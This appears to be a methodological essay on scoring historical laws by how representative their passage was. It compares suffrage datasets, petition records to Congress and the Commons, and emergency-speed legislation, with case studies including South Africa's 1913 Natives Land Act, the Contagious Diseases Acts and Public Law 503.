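The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes a suffrage series that starts in 1789. *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) defines suffrage as the percentage of adult citizens with the legal right to vote in national elections. The measure disregards restrictions based on age, residence, criminal conviction, military service or legal incompetence. A country where all men and no women can vote gets exactly 50 per cent. If the law also set tests of property, literacy or race, V-Dem's coders estimated the share from statistics on wealth, literacy and the size of ethnic groups. Where information was very poor, they used conditions in similar countries.

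V-Dem has a second series, starting in 1900, that covers people who could vote in practice, according to the codebook. In the codebook's example, a country suspends elections and this figure falls to zero, while the percentage with the legal right to vote may stay at 100. The entry does not mention intimidation or biased registrars, so the series may not measure them.

The 2026 edition keeps the main definition, according to Our World in Data's *Share of population with suffrage* (2026), which republishes the legal series. Our World in Data also fills gaps with figures from larger states. For Bangladesh, it uses figures from Pakistan for 1947–70 and from colonial India for earlier years, so anyone coding a Bengali law should check which territory the number covers.

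The *Political Institutions and Political Events (PIPE) Data Set* (Przeworski, 2013) classifies voting rules instead of estimating the percentage of people who could vote. One digit records which men could vote, from property owners only to all men, and another records whether women could vote on equal terms, on narrower terms or not at all. A separate field lists exclusions by ethnicity, territory, religion or politics, with its own code for enslaved people. PIPE mainly records the law, but it leaves out some legal restrictions that officials did not enforce. It also gives voters as a share of the total population in election years, but this series mixes registered with eligible voters, and for some countries the compilers did not know which they had.

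*A Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy*, by Skaaning, Gerring and Bartusevičius (2015), started from PIPE and recorded only whether virtually all male citizens could vote and whether virtually all female citizens could. The answer for men is therefore "no" whether 18 or 60 per cent of them could vote.

| Dataset | Law or practice | Enslaved people | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, main series | Law | No stated rule | Outside the denominator, except in colonies, where all adult inhabitants count |
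| PIPE | Mainly law | Separate exclusion code | Rules on immigrants and foreign residents ignored |
| Lexical Index | Law | No stated rule | Outside the question, which concerns citizens |

Without a rule on whether to count enslaved people, the reported share of people who could vote can double. Imagine 100 adults, of whom 50 are enslaved and have no citizenship, 25 are free men and 25 are free women. If all the free men can vote, voters make up 50 per cent of citizens but 25 per cent of adults. A law on the capture of runaways would look twice as legitimate under the citizen measure, because that measure excludes the enslaved people the law targets.

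None of these series was designed to score individual laws. PIPE and the Lexical Index record the rules in force on 31 December, and V-Dem counts a change in the suffrage from the calendar year of the reform. A reform in November can therefore change the value for a year whose election was held in May. PIPE also leaves its franchise code blank where regions set their own voting rules, so it has no code for the United States in any year or for South Africa before 1968.

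### British voters from 1832 to 1918

Britain extended the vote in stages and kept unusually good records of it.

| Reform Act | Territory | Voters afterwards | Share of adult men | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | England and Wales | about 650,000 | 18% | about 9% |
| 1867 | England and Wales | about 2 million | about 36% | about 18% |
| 1884 | United Kingdom | about 5.6 million | 60% | about 30% |
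| 1918 | United Kingdom | 21.4 million | nearly all | almost 80% |

The figures for 1832 come from the Open University's *Parliamentary reform*, which puts the electorate before the act at 366,000. The Victorian Web puts it at 435,000, with another 217,000 voters added by the act. The two sources agree on the total afterwards, but the increase is 78 per cent in the first and 50 per cent in the second. No register can settle the difference, because Britain had no registration of voters before 1832, according to the encyclopedia entry *Reform Acts*. A coder scoring a law of 1820 should therefore enter a range for the size of the electorate.

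UK Parliament's *The Great Reform Act 1832 gallery* is the source for the figures of two million voters in 1867 and 60 per cent of men after 1884. The percentages for 1867 are a rough calculation from a population of about 22 million, a quarter of them adult men. LSE's *History of General Elections* reports that about 40 per cent of men and all women still had no vote at the election of 1885. The total of 5.6 million voters, from the Hungerford Virtual Museum's *Parliamentary Reform*, was 16 per cent of the whole population. UK Parliament's *Influence and indifference* puts the share of men who could vote in 1908 at about 60 per cent, little changed from a generation earlier.

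The December 1918 register had 21,392,322 names, 8,479,156 of them women's, according to *Electoral Register Timescales*. Women made up about 40 per cent of the voters but more than half of the adults. The last column is based on an assumed adult population of about 27 million. It slightly overstates the share of adults who could vote, because some business owners and university graduates had a second vote until 1948.

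### When the legal right was worth little

In practice, access to the vote could fall far short of the legal right, as it did in Mississippi. Since 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race, and the voting rules in Mississippi's 1890 constitution did not mention race. They required voters to pay a poll tax and, from 1892, to pass a test. White local officials judged whether a voter could read a section of the state constitution, or could understand or reasonably interpret it when an official read it aloud.

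In 1892 fewer than 9,000 of Mississippi's roughly 150,000 Black men of voting age, about 6 per cent, were registered to vote. The written literacy test alone cannot explain so low a figure. In the 1890 census, about four in ten Black Mississippians aged ten or over could read and write, and the "understanding" clause formally allowed men who could not to register. The poll tax, also a legal condition, may explain part of the gap. Violence and registrars' discretion explain much of the rest, but the totals do not show how much each cause contributed.

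The national datasets are of little help here. Skaaning and colleagues leave out informal restrictions on voting and give the American South before 1965 as an example, and Przeworski codes no franchise for the United States. A coder would have to use the state's own registration returns, which are evidence from the time of enactment for any law passed after officials compiled them.

The score should normally use the practical figure, because the fear of losing votes that McAdams describes does not apply to people whom a registrar will turn away. The legal figure should be recorded separately, since a wide gap between the two is a sign of obstruction. Low registration alone does not prove obstruction, because some people could register but have not bothered to, and they may still do so if a legislator angers them.

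### The people on whom the law falls

Using the national share of people who can vote counts every voter equally, whichever law is being judged. The narrower *affected-group franchise* is the share of people burdened by a law who can vote. If a law burdens 50,000 adults and 10,000 of them can vote, the affected-group franchise is 20 per cent, whatever the national share.

The share of all adults who could vote can differ from the share among the people a law affected, as two British laws show. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 aimed to make the able-bodied poor enter a workhouse if they wanted public relief. Almost none of them could vote, because women had no vote, borough registers excluded men who had recently received relief, and few farm labourers met the property test in the counties. The income tax of 1842 fell on people with incomes above £150 a year, and most of the men among them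 probably had enough property to vote. Less than a tenth of British adults could vote when each law was passed, so the national share would count equally against both.

When a repudiated law and its comparison law come from the same legislature, the same electorate chose the members who passed them. The national share of people who could vote is therefore identical for both laws and cannot distinguish them. This measure is useful mainly for comparing laws from different countries or periods.

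To find the affected group, a coder should read the bill, the debates and the official papers available at the time. Some laws name their targets. Others, such as tariffs, spread the cost so widely that nearly everyone is affected and the two shares are about the same. If a law turned out to burden people whom nobody could have foreseen, counting them as affected would make the score depend on later knowledge.

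The national share of adults who can vote can also hide the exclusion of a small minority. If 95 per cent of adults can vote and a law affects only the other 5 per cent, the national figure is high even though none of the people affected can vote.

### South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913

The Natives Land Act received assent on 16 June 1913, three years after four British colonies joined to form the Union of South Africa. Outside scheduled areas, it barred Africans, whom it called "natives", from buying or renting land from non-Africans unless the Governor-General approved. The scheduled areas covered about 7 per cent of the country, though Africans were two-thirds of the population. South Africa has since repudiated the act. Parliament repealed it in 1991, and the constitution of 1996 gives a right to restitution or other redress to people who lost property under racially discriminatory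 laws after 19 June 1913, the day the act took effect.

Each province kept its own voting rules after union. Only white men could vote in the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, and Natal's rules allowed only a handful of Africans to vote. In the Cape, men of any race could vote if they met a property or wage requirement and could write their name, address and occupation. About 6,600 Africans had qualified there by 1909, along with some 14,000 men classed as "Coloured", the official term for people of mixed ancestry.

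Nationally, at most around 12 per cent of adults could vote, assuming that half the population were adults. The act of 1909 that created the Union recorded about 350,000 white men of voting age, and the Cape had about 21,000 African and Coloured voters, for a total of about 371,000. The census of 1911 recorded a population of about 6 million.

For the affected group, the same method starts from 4 million Africans, about 2 million of them adults. Of these adults, 6,600 were voters, so the affected-group franchise was about 0.3 per cent, or one adult in 300. Even if the number of adults were wrong by a quarter, the result would still be well under 1 per cent.

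The distribution of seats made even those votes easy to ignore. The House of Assembly had 121 members, of whom 70 came from the three provinces where Africans had almost no votes. Those 70 could pass a bill without support from the Cape, where Africans were less than 5 per cent of the electorate. Only people of European descent could sit in either house, though Africans could and did petition against the bill.

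Under one clause, the act did not apply to a person in the Cape if it would prevent him from acquiring the property he needed to become a voter. In 1917 a court held that the act's restrictions could not be enforced on Africans in that province. A coder must ignore the ruling, which came after the cut-off date, but can use the clause. If the coder counts only Africans outside the Cape as affected, the share of the group who could vote falls from 0.3 per cent to practically nothing.

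The exemption seems to support McAdams, since Africans received some protection in the one province where they had an appreciable number of votes. But ministers may have added the exemption to avoid a constitutional hurdle, not because they feared African voters. The Union's constitution protected the Cape franchise, and Parliament could take it away on grounds of race only with a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together.

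### How few voters a majority can rest on

A recorded majority looks different once the franchise is included. Suppose a country has 100 districts, each with 10,000 adults, of whom 2,000 can vote. Two candidates stand in every district and every voter turns out. A candidate needs 1,001 votes to win. If 60 members then pass a law, the smallest number of people who could have elected them is 60 × 1,001, or 60,060, out of a million adults. That is little more than 6 per cent:

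0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06

The figure of 6 per cent is the minimum if each district had two candidates. If all 60 members had won every vote in their districts, their supporters would have been 12 per cent of adults. With three candidates in each district, a member could win with just over a third of the votes, which would lower the minimum to about 4 per cent. A candidate with no opponent could win without any votes.

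The figure does not show that 6 per cent of adults supported the law, because people choose candidates for many reasons, often before anyone has drafted the bill. Some people who voted for the winners may have opposed the law, and some who voted for the losers or had no vote may have supported it. The figure also does not show who the 6 per cent were. They could include most of the people the law burdened or none of them.

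Restricted suffrage only partly explains why the figure is as low as 6 per cent. If every adult could have voted, the same formula would give 30 per cent. The actual figure is a fifth of that because only a fifth of adults could vote. A discounting rule that used both the 6 per cent and the enfranchised share would therefore penalise the law twice for the same restriction.

### Virtual representation and its critics

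An old defence of narrow electorates is that people can have their interests represented without having a vote. Thomas Whately, a British Treasury official who helped draft the Stamp Act of 1765, used it to justify taxing the American colonies. He argued that nine-tenths of the people in Britain did not vote either, and that every member of Parliament was bound to consider the interests of the whole nation. Supporters called this *virtual representation*. On this view, it is not a defect if none of the people affected by a law could vote, as long as the members shared their interests.

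The best reply came the same year from Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer. He accepted that a British non-voter might be virtually represented, since a tax on him would normally fall on voters and members of Parliament too. But a tax on the colonists spared British voters and could even lower their own taxes. Because their interests were opposed, the voters gave the colonists no protection.

In a letter of 1792, Edmund Burke, who sat in the House of Commons, defended virtual representation where representatives and the people they acted for had common interests and sympathy with each other. He thought it would not last unless some of those people could actually vote. He was writing about the Catholics of Ireland, who could not vote at the time.

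South Africa wrote a form of virtual representation into its constitution. Of the 40 senators, the government appointed four mainly for their knowledge of the "reasonable wants and wishes" of the country's non-white peoples. These four could speak against the Natives Land Act but could not stop it. The act also fails Dulany's test. It formally restricted white people too, by barring them from acquiring land in the scheduled areas, but it left them free to deal in land with one another in most of the country.

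The opposing view is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The main argument for this view is that people usually know their own interests better than those who claim to speak for them, and a vote lets them punish neglect. The strongest objection is that the principle would include too many people. A tariff affects foreign workers, and a mining law may affect people not yet born. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle, followed consistently, would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything, because nobody can tell who will be affected until the voters have decided.

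Defenders can answer by limiting the claim to people the law binds. Africans in the Transvaal clearly qualify, since the Land Act made their contracts illegal. Chinese labourers still in China in 1882 are a harder case, because the exclusion act barred them from a country where they did not live. A coder can report the affected-group franchise with and without such people.

Virtual representation has also had successes. In 1842 the British Parliament banned women, girls and boys under ten from working underground in mines. None of them could vote, and some women lost wages they needed, but later generations have not condemned the ban. The act would be a useful comparison law because a rule based only on whether the affected group could vote would give it a very low score. Adding a separate field for whether voters carried the same burden would not raise its score, since adult men could still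 work underground.

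## Petitions for and against a law

Most adults in mid-Victorian Britain could not vote for the House of Commons, but any of them could petition it. A petition is a written request to someone in authority, signed by one or more people. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the right to petition, and women and Native Americans petitioned Congress for more than a century before they had the vote nationally. Petitions can therefore show what people thought of a bill, including people who could not vote.

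A petition presented against a bill before it passed is good evidence that somebody objected and that legislators could have known it. A lack of petitions is much weaker evidence that nobody objected, because people had to hear of the bill, draft a petition, collect names and get it to the capital before the final vote.

### How a petition reached the record

The core of a petition was its "prayer", the passage that stated what the petitioners wanted. According to Blackhawk, Carpenter and colleagues in *Congressional Representation by Petition*, a member of Congress by custom presented the petition, and the chamber heard some or all of the prayer read aloud. The chamber then either *referred* the petition, usually to a committee but sometimes to a government department or a court, or *tabled* it, which postponed consideration briefly or permanently. After a rule change in 1842, members of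 the House of Representatives filed petitions with the clerk.

The clerk normally recorded who presented the petition, who sent it and from where, what it asked for, and whether the chamber tabled or referred it. Blackhawk, Carpenter and colleagues quote a typical entry from December 1891 in *The Contours of American Congressional Petitioning, 1789-1949*. Senator Hoar presented the petition of A. G. Loomis "and other citizens" of Greenfield, Massachusetts, who wanted the Chicago world's fair closed on Sundays, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The entry does not record how many people signed.

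The House of Commons kept similar entries in its journals until the 1830s. Its clerks seldom counted signatures, and as petitions multiplied they sometimes listed only the places that had sent them. Members could also open a debate by presenting a petition. These debates took up so much time that in 1833 the House restricted speeches on petitions and set up a Select Committee on Public Petitions to count and classify the petitions. (A "public" petition asks for a general measure rather than a local or personal one.) The committee's reports give each petition's date, place and number of signatures, and how the petitioners described themselves, but the petitions themselves have not survived.

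### Half a million petitions to Congress

The Congressional Petitions Database, which Blackhawk and colleagues built, lists over 537,000 petitions that members of Congress introduced between 1789 and 1949. Its compilers wrote software to find the entries in the journals of both chambers and, for later years, also in the *Congressional Record*. The entries are dated, so a coder can separate petitions that arrived before a law passed from those that came after.

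At least 983 of the petitions came from Native Americans, or 1,139 counting missionaries and societies plausibly acting for them. The share from women depends on how researchers identify them. Clerks used a general word such as "women" or "ladies" for 0.5 per cent of petitions. Including words such as "widow" and "mother" raises the share to 1.6 per cent, and adding female first names raises it to 7.1 per cent. All three figures are minimums, because a woman who petitioned as an "inhabitant" of a town may not appear in any of them. Blackhawk and colleagues left out African Americans because the database entries seldom identify them.

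Blackhawk and colleagues tested whether Congress dismissed these petitions more readily than others by comparing how often it tabled them on arrival, allowing for differences in subject and period. Congress tabled 3.2 per cent of all petitions but only 1.6 per cent of those from Native Americans, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The rate for women's petitions was 0.27 percentage points below average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

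Blackhawk and colleagues conclude that petitioners without the vote got much the same initial treatment as everyone else. This equality is narrow, because a committee could ignore a petition as easily as the whole chamber could, and the study did not establish which petitions led to bills or laws. Thousands of the women who petitioned were widows asking for pensions, a request that Congress took seriously, so the average could hide worse treatment of women who petitioned about politics.

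The database also depends on what the clerks recorded. They sometimes entered a bundle of petitions as "sundry", and petitions that no member formally introduced are missing. To check for omissions, Blackhawk and colleagues searched the House's papers in the National Archives for a period ending in 1835, which includes the fight over Indian removal. All 42 petitions from groups that named their tribe were in the database. But 19 petitions from individual Native Americans were not in the journals, perhaps because the clerks had not noted who sent them. For these years, a coder can rely much more on the count of tribal petitions than on the count of petitions from individuals.

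A coder studying a single law should search the text of the requests rather than rely on the database's subject labels. Software assigned most of the labels from a list of over 100 subjects, and in a test it matched the human coders' choice 70 per cent of the time, according to Blackhawk and colleagues. The database's most serious gap is its lack of systematic figures for signatures, so one widow's request and a petition from ten thousand people each count as one.

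### The gag rule

In 1836 the House of Representatives resolved to table every petition about slavery. This "gag rule", which lasted in various forms until 1844, was a response to a large number of abolitionist petitions. Women had collected a disproportionate share of the signatures on these petitions. At the height of petitioning in these decades, Congress received about five petitions for every 10,000 people.

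Blackhawk and colleagues found that while the rule was in force, the House was more likely to table petitions from people who described themselves as women than petitions from others. They see this as silencing women's voices. But chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in nine, so the evidence is only suggestive. The rule applied to a petition's subject, not the petitioner's sex, and it may have affected women more because so many of them petitioned about slavery.

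A discounting rule can use the gag rule without settling that question. If a legislature has announced that it will not consider petitions on a subject, any law it then passes on that subject has a defect in its origin, and the coder can establish this from the rules of the House. The coder could also record who was denied the right to petition altogether. In 1837, for example, the House resolved that enslaved people had no such right.

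Petition counts from the gag years need careful interpretation because the rule provoked more petitioning and some petitions may be missing. Blackhawk and colleagues write in one paper that clerks dutifully recorded the slavery petitions, but in the other that their totals leave out petitions that went unrecorded because of the gag. A change in the rule may partly explain the difference. The House at first received and tabled such petitions, but in 1840 it began refusing to receive them at all.

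### A million petitions to the House of Commons

Huzzey and Miller (2020), in *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*, report 953,926 public petitions with almost 165 million signatures to the British House of Commons between 1833 and 1918. They report about 47,000 more petitions from 1780 to 1832.

| | Congress, 1789–1949 | Commons, 1780–1832 | Commons, 1833–1918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions | over 537,000 | about 47,000 | 953,926 |
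| Signatures | no systematic figures | none | about 165 million |
| Dates | day of presentation | day of presentation | session only |
| First response | tabled or referred | none | none |

The main difficulty with the British figures is dating the petitions. In *Public Petitions to the House of Commons, 1780-1918*, the guide to their data, Huzzey and Miller explain that the file for 1833–1918 has only a total for each subject in each session, a parliamentary sitting that usually lasted several months. If a bill became law in May and the session ended in August, a total of 300 petitions against it doesn't show how many came before the law passed. To apply the cut-off date, a coder has to go back to the committee's reports, which are now digitized.

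The file separates petitions for a bill, petitions against it, and petitions to amend it. The London Water Bill of 1902 has seven entries, including one for petitioners who wanted the metropolitan boroughs to have seats on the new water board. A coder should not count those petitioners as opponents of the bill, since some may have welcomed the rest of it.

### The Contagious Diseases Acts

On 31 March 1871 the Commons received a petition, signed by a quarter of a million women, to repeal the Contagious Diseases Acts. It was five miles long when unrolled and too big for the table where petitions normally went, so it lay on the floor of the chamber.

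Parliament passed four Contagious Diseases Acts between 1864 and 1869 to reduce venereal disease in the armed services, as *Opposition to the Contagious Diseases Acts, 1864-1886* (2014) explains. The Acts applied in certain garrison towns and ports, and by 1869 police in 18 districts could bring a woman before a magistrate on suspicion of being a prostitute. She then had to undergo repeated internal examinations. A doctor who found her infected could have her detained in hospital for up to nine months, and she could go to prison for missing an examination. The Acts did not require soldiers or sailors to be examined. The Commons voted to condemn the compulsory examinations in 1883 and Parliament repealed the Acts in 1886, so they count as repudiated laws.

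The great petition against the four Acts arrived more than six years after the first one passed and 19 months after the last, so its signatures cannot count toward any Act's score. A coder has to find out what opposition existed before each Act passed.

Florence Nightingale, the reformer of army nursing, opposed police control of prostitution before it became law in 1864. Woolaston, in *19th century feminism and the fight for the rights of sex workers*, an article in a student history magazine, reports that Nightingale used statistics to show that it made no difference to hospital admissions for venereal disease. Nightingale circulated her paper privately, so it shows that the government had heard the objection but provides little evidence of public opinion.

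Holmes Coote, a surgeon who helped start the movement behind the 1866 Act, later wrote that the movement's founders would have rejected compulsory examination. A coder could use this claim only if a document from 1866 or earlier supported it, because Coote's memory may have changed once the policy became controversial. The yearly total of petitions is also unsuitable, because the session continued for two months after the Act received assent in June and the total may include petitions from those months.

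The 1868 law was a short amendment for Ireland. It needs to be checked separately because objections to the main Acts may not have extended to it.

By 1869, more opposition to the Contagious Diseases Acts was on record. In 1868 a surgeon named Skey had told a House of Lords inquiry that venereal disease was less common and less severe than the Acts' supporters claimed. Those supporters already had an association pressing to extend the Acts to more places. The extension received assent on 11 August 1869. According to Hansard, the Liberal MP William Fowler complained the following May that it had "passed without discussion, when most of us were out of town".

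Fowler had reason to exaggerate because he was moving a bill to repeal the Acts, and he spoke nine months after the cut-off date. But he was describing events before that date, and a coder can check his claim in the reports of debates for the summer of 1869. Little (2018), in *Forbidden Ground*, also refers to the Acts' "quiet passage". The 1864 and 1869 sessions each ended on the day that year's Act received assent, so the yearly totals for these two laws contain no later petitions. Anyone searching those totals for "contagious diseases" should leave out the petitions about sick cattle, which Parliament dealt with under almost the same name.

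Public opposition grew within a year of the last Act. The writer Harriet Martineau attacked the Acts in a series of newspaper articles, and women formed a national association to fight them. According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons in July 1870 that 700 or 800 petitions for repeal, with nearly 500,000 signatures, had arrived that session. Some of the new opponents may have changed their minds after seeing how the police used their powers. Others probably learned only then what the Acts said, and Fowler believed that many MPs still did not know.

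The lack of petitions in 1869 was therefore poor evidence of consent. The women subject to the Acts had particular reason not to sign one, since doing so could draw the attention of the police. A coder should record the number of petitions and, separately, whether the people affected had enough notice to send any. If they did not, a count of zero should not change the score. The petitions of the 1870s and 1880s can still be used to judge the 1886 repeal, because they date from the period leading up to its passage.

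### Organised campaigns

Large numbers of petitions usually came from organised campaigns. Huzzey and Miller found that after 1833 about 1 per cent of subjects attracted more than 500 petitions in a session, but those subjects accounted for 62 per cent of all petitions. Campaigners sent out printed forms and sometimes paid people to collect names. The Anti-Corn Law League, which opposed taxes on imported grain, spent over £1,000 on petitions in about eight months of 1845 and 1846.

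The temperance movement shows how much the number of petitions depended on organised groups. Between 1869 and 1872 the Commons received 15,808 petitions for a bill that would have let districts ban the sale of alcohol. In 1873 it received 35, because the leading temperance society had declared a break from petitioning. A coder who knew only the 1873 figure might well conclude, wrongly, that support for the bill had vanished. It would help to record whether an organised group was active on each side and when it was founded.

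Objectors may also have complained to somebody other than the Commons. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 was widely hated, but apart from campaigns in 1837–38 and 1878–79, people sent Parliament relatively few petitions against it. Many instead addressed the commissioners and local boards that ran poor relief. The British figures also omit petitions to the monarch and the House of Lords. Huzzey and Miller note in *The Politics of Petitioning* that the Lords kept no systematic record of the petitions it received.

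### Duplicate, forged and unwilling signatures

The 165 million British signatures came from fewer than 165 million people, because anyone who signed petitions on three subjects, or on one subject in three successive years, is counted three times. This does not matter much for a single bill in a single session, unless people signed more than one petition against it.

Forgery is a more serious problem with using petitions as evidence. In March 1883 an MP presented a petition from Whitehaven, supposedly with 414 signatures, to repeal the Contagious Diseases Acts. According to Hansard, the Select Committee on Public Petitions found that 121 of the signatures were in the same handwriting and refused to count them. One man declared that he had been misled into signing a blank sheet and had added his parents' names without their permission. In 1869 a group campaigning for Sunday observance took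 one of its own paid canvassers to court for forging names.

Some irregular signatures were made in good faith. People who could not write might ask a neighbour to sign for them, and workers sometimes used false names to avoid punishment by employers or landlords. But landlords and employers were also accused of extorting signatures, which inspecting the handwriting would not reveal.

A coder can treat the official count as a maximum and test how much the scores depend on it. False names made up 29 per cent of the Whitehaven total. If cutting every signature count by 30 per cent changes which laws score lowest, the counts are not reliable enough for the weight the rule gives them. Most petitions probably had a smaller share of false names than Whitehaven's, since the committee singled it out for serious irregularities.

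### Counter-petitions

Large petition campaigns often provoked opposing ones. In 1908, 1.2 million people petitioned for a bill that would have let localities refuse licences to sell alcohol, and almost 1.6 million petitioned against it. Opponents had about 57 per cent of the signatures. An alliance of drinkers and the drink industry had gathered the signatures against the bill, and churches had mobilised its supporters, so this share partly reflects which side was better organised.

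Counting petitions on each side can also penalise a law for protecting an unpopular minority. In 1829 Parliament let Roman Catholics sit as members and hold most public offices. According to Huzzey and Miller, petitions against the change, mostly from Great Britain, outnumbered those in favour, mostly from Ireland. Catholic emancipation would make a good comparison law because later generations have not condemned it, but a rule that subtracted opposing petitions from supporting ones would mark it down.

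It would be safer to consider petitions from the people a law burdens separately from other petitions. Protestants who objected to sitting beside Catholics in Parliament lost much less from the 1829 law than Catholics had lost from being excluded. Sorting petitioners this way takes some judgement, but it can draw on descriptions that clerks copied down at the time, such as "Catholic inhabitants" of a town.

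### Adjusting for population and literacy

Where signature counts exist, a coder should divide them by the number of adults in the group the signers came from. The great petition had a quarter of a million signatures, but the United Kingdom had roughly 9 million adult women in 1871, so fewer than 3 per cent of them signed. 500 signatures from a tribe of 1,000 adults would show far broader opposition than 5,000 from a large city.

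When comparing petitions from different periods, it is useful to measure their share of all petitions that session as well as their number per head, because petitioning can grow much faster than population. The Commons received 144 public petitions in 1801 and 18,056 in 1841. The population of Great Britain grew by 76 per cent over those years, so petitions per head rose about seventyfold. Twenty petitions against a bill would have been 14 per cent of the total in 1801 but 0.1 per cent in 1841.

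Petitioning also varied by region. In the United States, North and South petitioned Congress at similar rates per head around 1800, but petitioning then grew quickly in the North and hardly at all in the South. Before 1865, the odds that a petition came from people describing themselves as women were about 36 times lower in the South than in the East. Southern women would probably have sent few petitions against a law that burdened them, however much they disliked it, so historians should compare the number they sent with what was normal for the region.

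Literacy is harder to adjust for. Suppose a law burdens 20,000 adults in each of two districts. In the first, 80 per cent can read and 4,000 sign a petition. In the second, 10 per cent can read and 1,000 sign.

| | Signatures | Share of all adults | Signatures per 100 literate adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 4,000 | 20% | 25 |
| Second district | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

Dividing signatures by the number of adults makes opposition look four times as strong in the first district, while dividing by the number of literate adults makes it look twice as strong in the second. The second method overcorrects, because people who could not write could sign with a mark, as Elizey Price of Kingswinford did in 1845 when she complained to the Commons about her arrest. But they depended on somebody else to draft the petition and tell them what it said, and dividing by all adults makes no allowance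 for that difficulty. A coder can report both figures, and give the second district a lower score for opposition only if it comes out lower on both.

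## Emergency conditions and speed of passage

A legislature in a hurry may leave people only a few days to petition against a bill, or none. Haste also leaves legislators less time to read the text, question witnesses and propose amendments. But some laws, such as one that reopens banks after a panic, have to pass quickly to do any good. A rule that discounted laws for speed alone would penalise these too, so a coder also needs evidence of why the legislature hurried.

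### Four facts to record

Emergencies, fast passage, suspended procedures and expiry dates often occur together, but each can occur without the others, so each needs its own field.

| Fact | Where to find it | What to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency or war | Official gazettes, such as the US *Federal Register* (from 1936) | Date and subject of the declaration |
| Days to pass | Journals and bill calendars | Days from introduction to final passage |
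| Suspended procedure | Journals, for motions to suspend rules or limit debate | Each stage as normal, shortened or skipped, and the length of debate |
| Expiry date | Text of the law as passed | None, a fixed date or the end of the emergency, and whether renewal needs a vote |

Recording only whether a law was passed during a declared emergency can be useless. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that the country had been in a declared emergency since March 1933, because no president had ended the one Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banking crisis. Every federal law passed in those 40 years would get a "yes", including the 1970 act that created Amtrak. The coder should therefore check that the declaration was recent and concerned the same subject as the law.

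Datasets help only a little. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss compiled global data on states of emergency for 1976–2007, which is too late for most of the laws a retrospective test would use. The Correlates of War project lists wars from 1816 onwards but omits emergencies over strikes, epidemics and bank runs. There is no known worldwide dataset of emergencies declared in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so for those years a coder has to work from the proclamations.

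The number of days a bill took to pass means little unless we know the legislature's usual pace. Ten days is very fast if the median bill takes 100 days and ordinary if it takes 12. Some legislatures also rush bills routinely. Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee regrets ‘constitutionally unacceptable’ fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation* reports that a House of Lords committee objected to the routine use of fast procedures for Northern Ireland bills, which it thought ministers could have introduced earlier.

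The British Parliament can take a bill through every stage in one day, so a coder who looked only for skipped stages would find nothing wrong. The US House of Representatives can suspend its rules by a two-thirds vote, which limits debate to 40 minutes and prevents floor amendments. Its printed calendars, such as *House Calendar 77th Congress* for 1941–42, are a good source for a bill's history.

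### Public Law 503

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone from areas it designated. The order carried no penalty, so the War Department asked Congress for one. Public Law 503 made it a misdemeanour to disobey the army's restrictions, punishable by up to a year in prison, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. The army then removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them US citizens. In 1988 Congress apologised for the removal as a whole, not specifically for Public Law 503, but the law was the means of enforcing the removal, so it can reasonably count as a repudiated law.

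*Personal Justice Denied*, the 1982 report of a commission Congress created to study the removal, gives most of the dates. The War Department was sending a draft to the Justice Department by 22 February. Secretary of War Henry Stimson sent the bill to Congress on 9 March, and a member of each chamber introduced it immediately. Both chambers passed it on 19 March. The Congressional Record (1942) for 2 April shows that the president approved it on 21 March. Officials had at least 15 days to work on the draft, and Congress had ten to consider the bill.

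The Senate discussed the bill for about an hour and the House for about 30 minutes. The Senate debate fills no more than five pages of the *Congressional Record* (vol. 88, part 2, pp. 2722–2726), according to the *Bibliography of Government Documents on Japanese Internment*. Both chambers passed the bill by voice vote. This was not peculiar to wartime, since Clinton and Lapinski found that war had no clear effect on the use of roll calls.

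Senator Robert Taft of Ohio, the bill's sharpest critic, called it "probably the 'sloppiest' criminal law I have ever read or seen anywhere", as quoted in *Personal Justice Denied*. He complained that it did not say who would set the restrictions, or how anyone would know that they applied in a particular zone. He thought courts would enforce such a law in wartime but find it unconstitutionally vague in peacetime. Senator John Danaher also wondered how people could tell what conduct would break the law. Yet Taft said he did not want to object, because everyone understood the bill's purpose, and he did not vote against it.

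A coder should record Taft's speech as a complaint about drafting, because he did not defend the people the army was about to remove. According to the commission, nobody in Congress publicly questioned the military need for the policy or its effect on citizens' freedom. The commission also found signs in the House debate that some members thought the bill applied only to aliens. If the debate record confirms this, their mistake is stronger evidence of poor deliberation than the ten-day timeline, because they misunderstood whom they were exposing to prosecution.

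Some better information was available before the vote, and more was about to be. *Plea Made for 'Loyal' Aliens*, a newspaper report from 13 March, quotes the American Civil Liberties Union, which called the army's order "far too sweeping to meet any proved need" and wanted every citizen to have a hearing before removal. A House committee had held hearings on the West Coast in late February, but its report, *National Defense Migration* (1942), is dated 19 March, the day of the vote, so few members can have read it before they voted.

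Public Law 503 also had no expiry date, although Congress was putting time limits in other laws then. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 was set to expire six months after the war. The same issue of the Congressional Record that lists Public Law 503 includes an act on scrap-metal tariffs that applied only during "the existing national emergency". A coder can count the missing time limit against Public Law 503, but not the fact that the law was not repealed until 1976.

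### A faster law that nobody repudiated

Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act of 1933 quickly. Roosevelt had closed every bank in the country after a wave of withdrawals, and the act let the government reopen the sound ones under licence. Most representatives voted without seeing a copy of the bill.

| | Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | Public Law 503, 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Bank closures, proclaimed 6 March 1933 | War with Japan, declared 8 December 1941 |
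| Introduction to passage | Less than a day | Ten days |
| House debate | About 40 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Final vote | Voice vote in the House, 73 to 7 in the Senate | Voice vote in both chambers |
| Expiry date | For some lending powers only | None |

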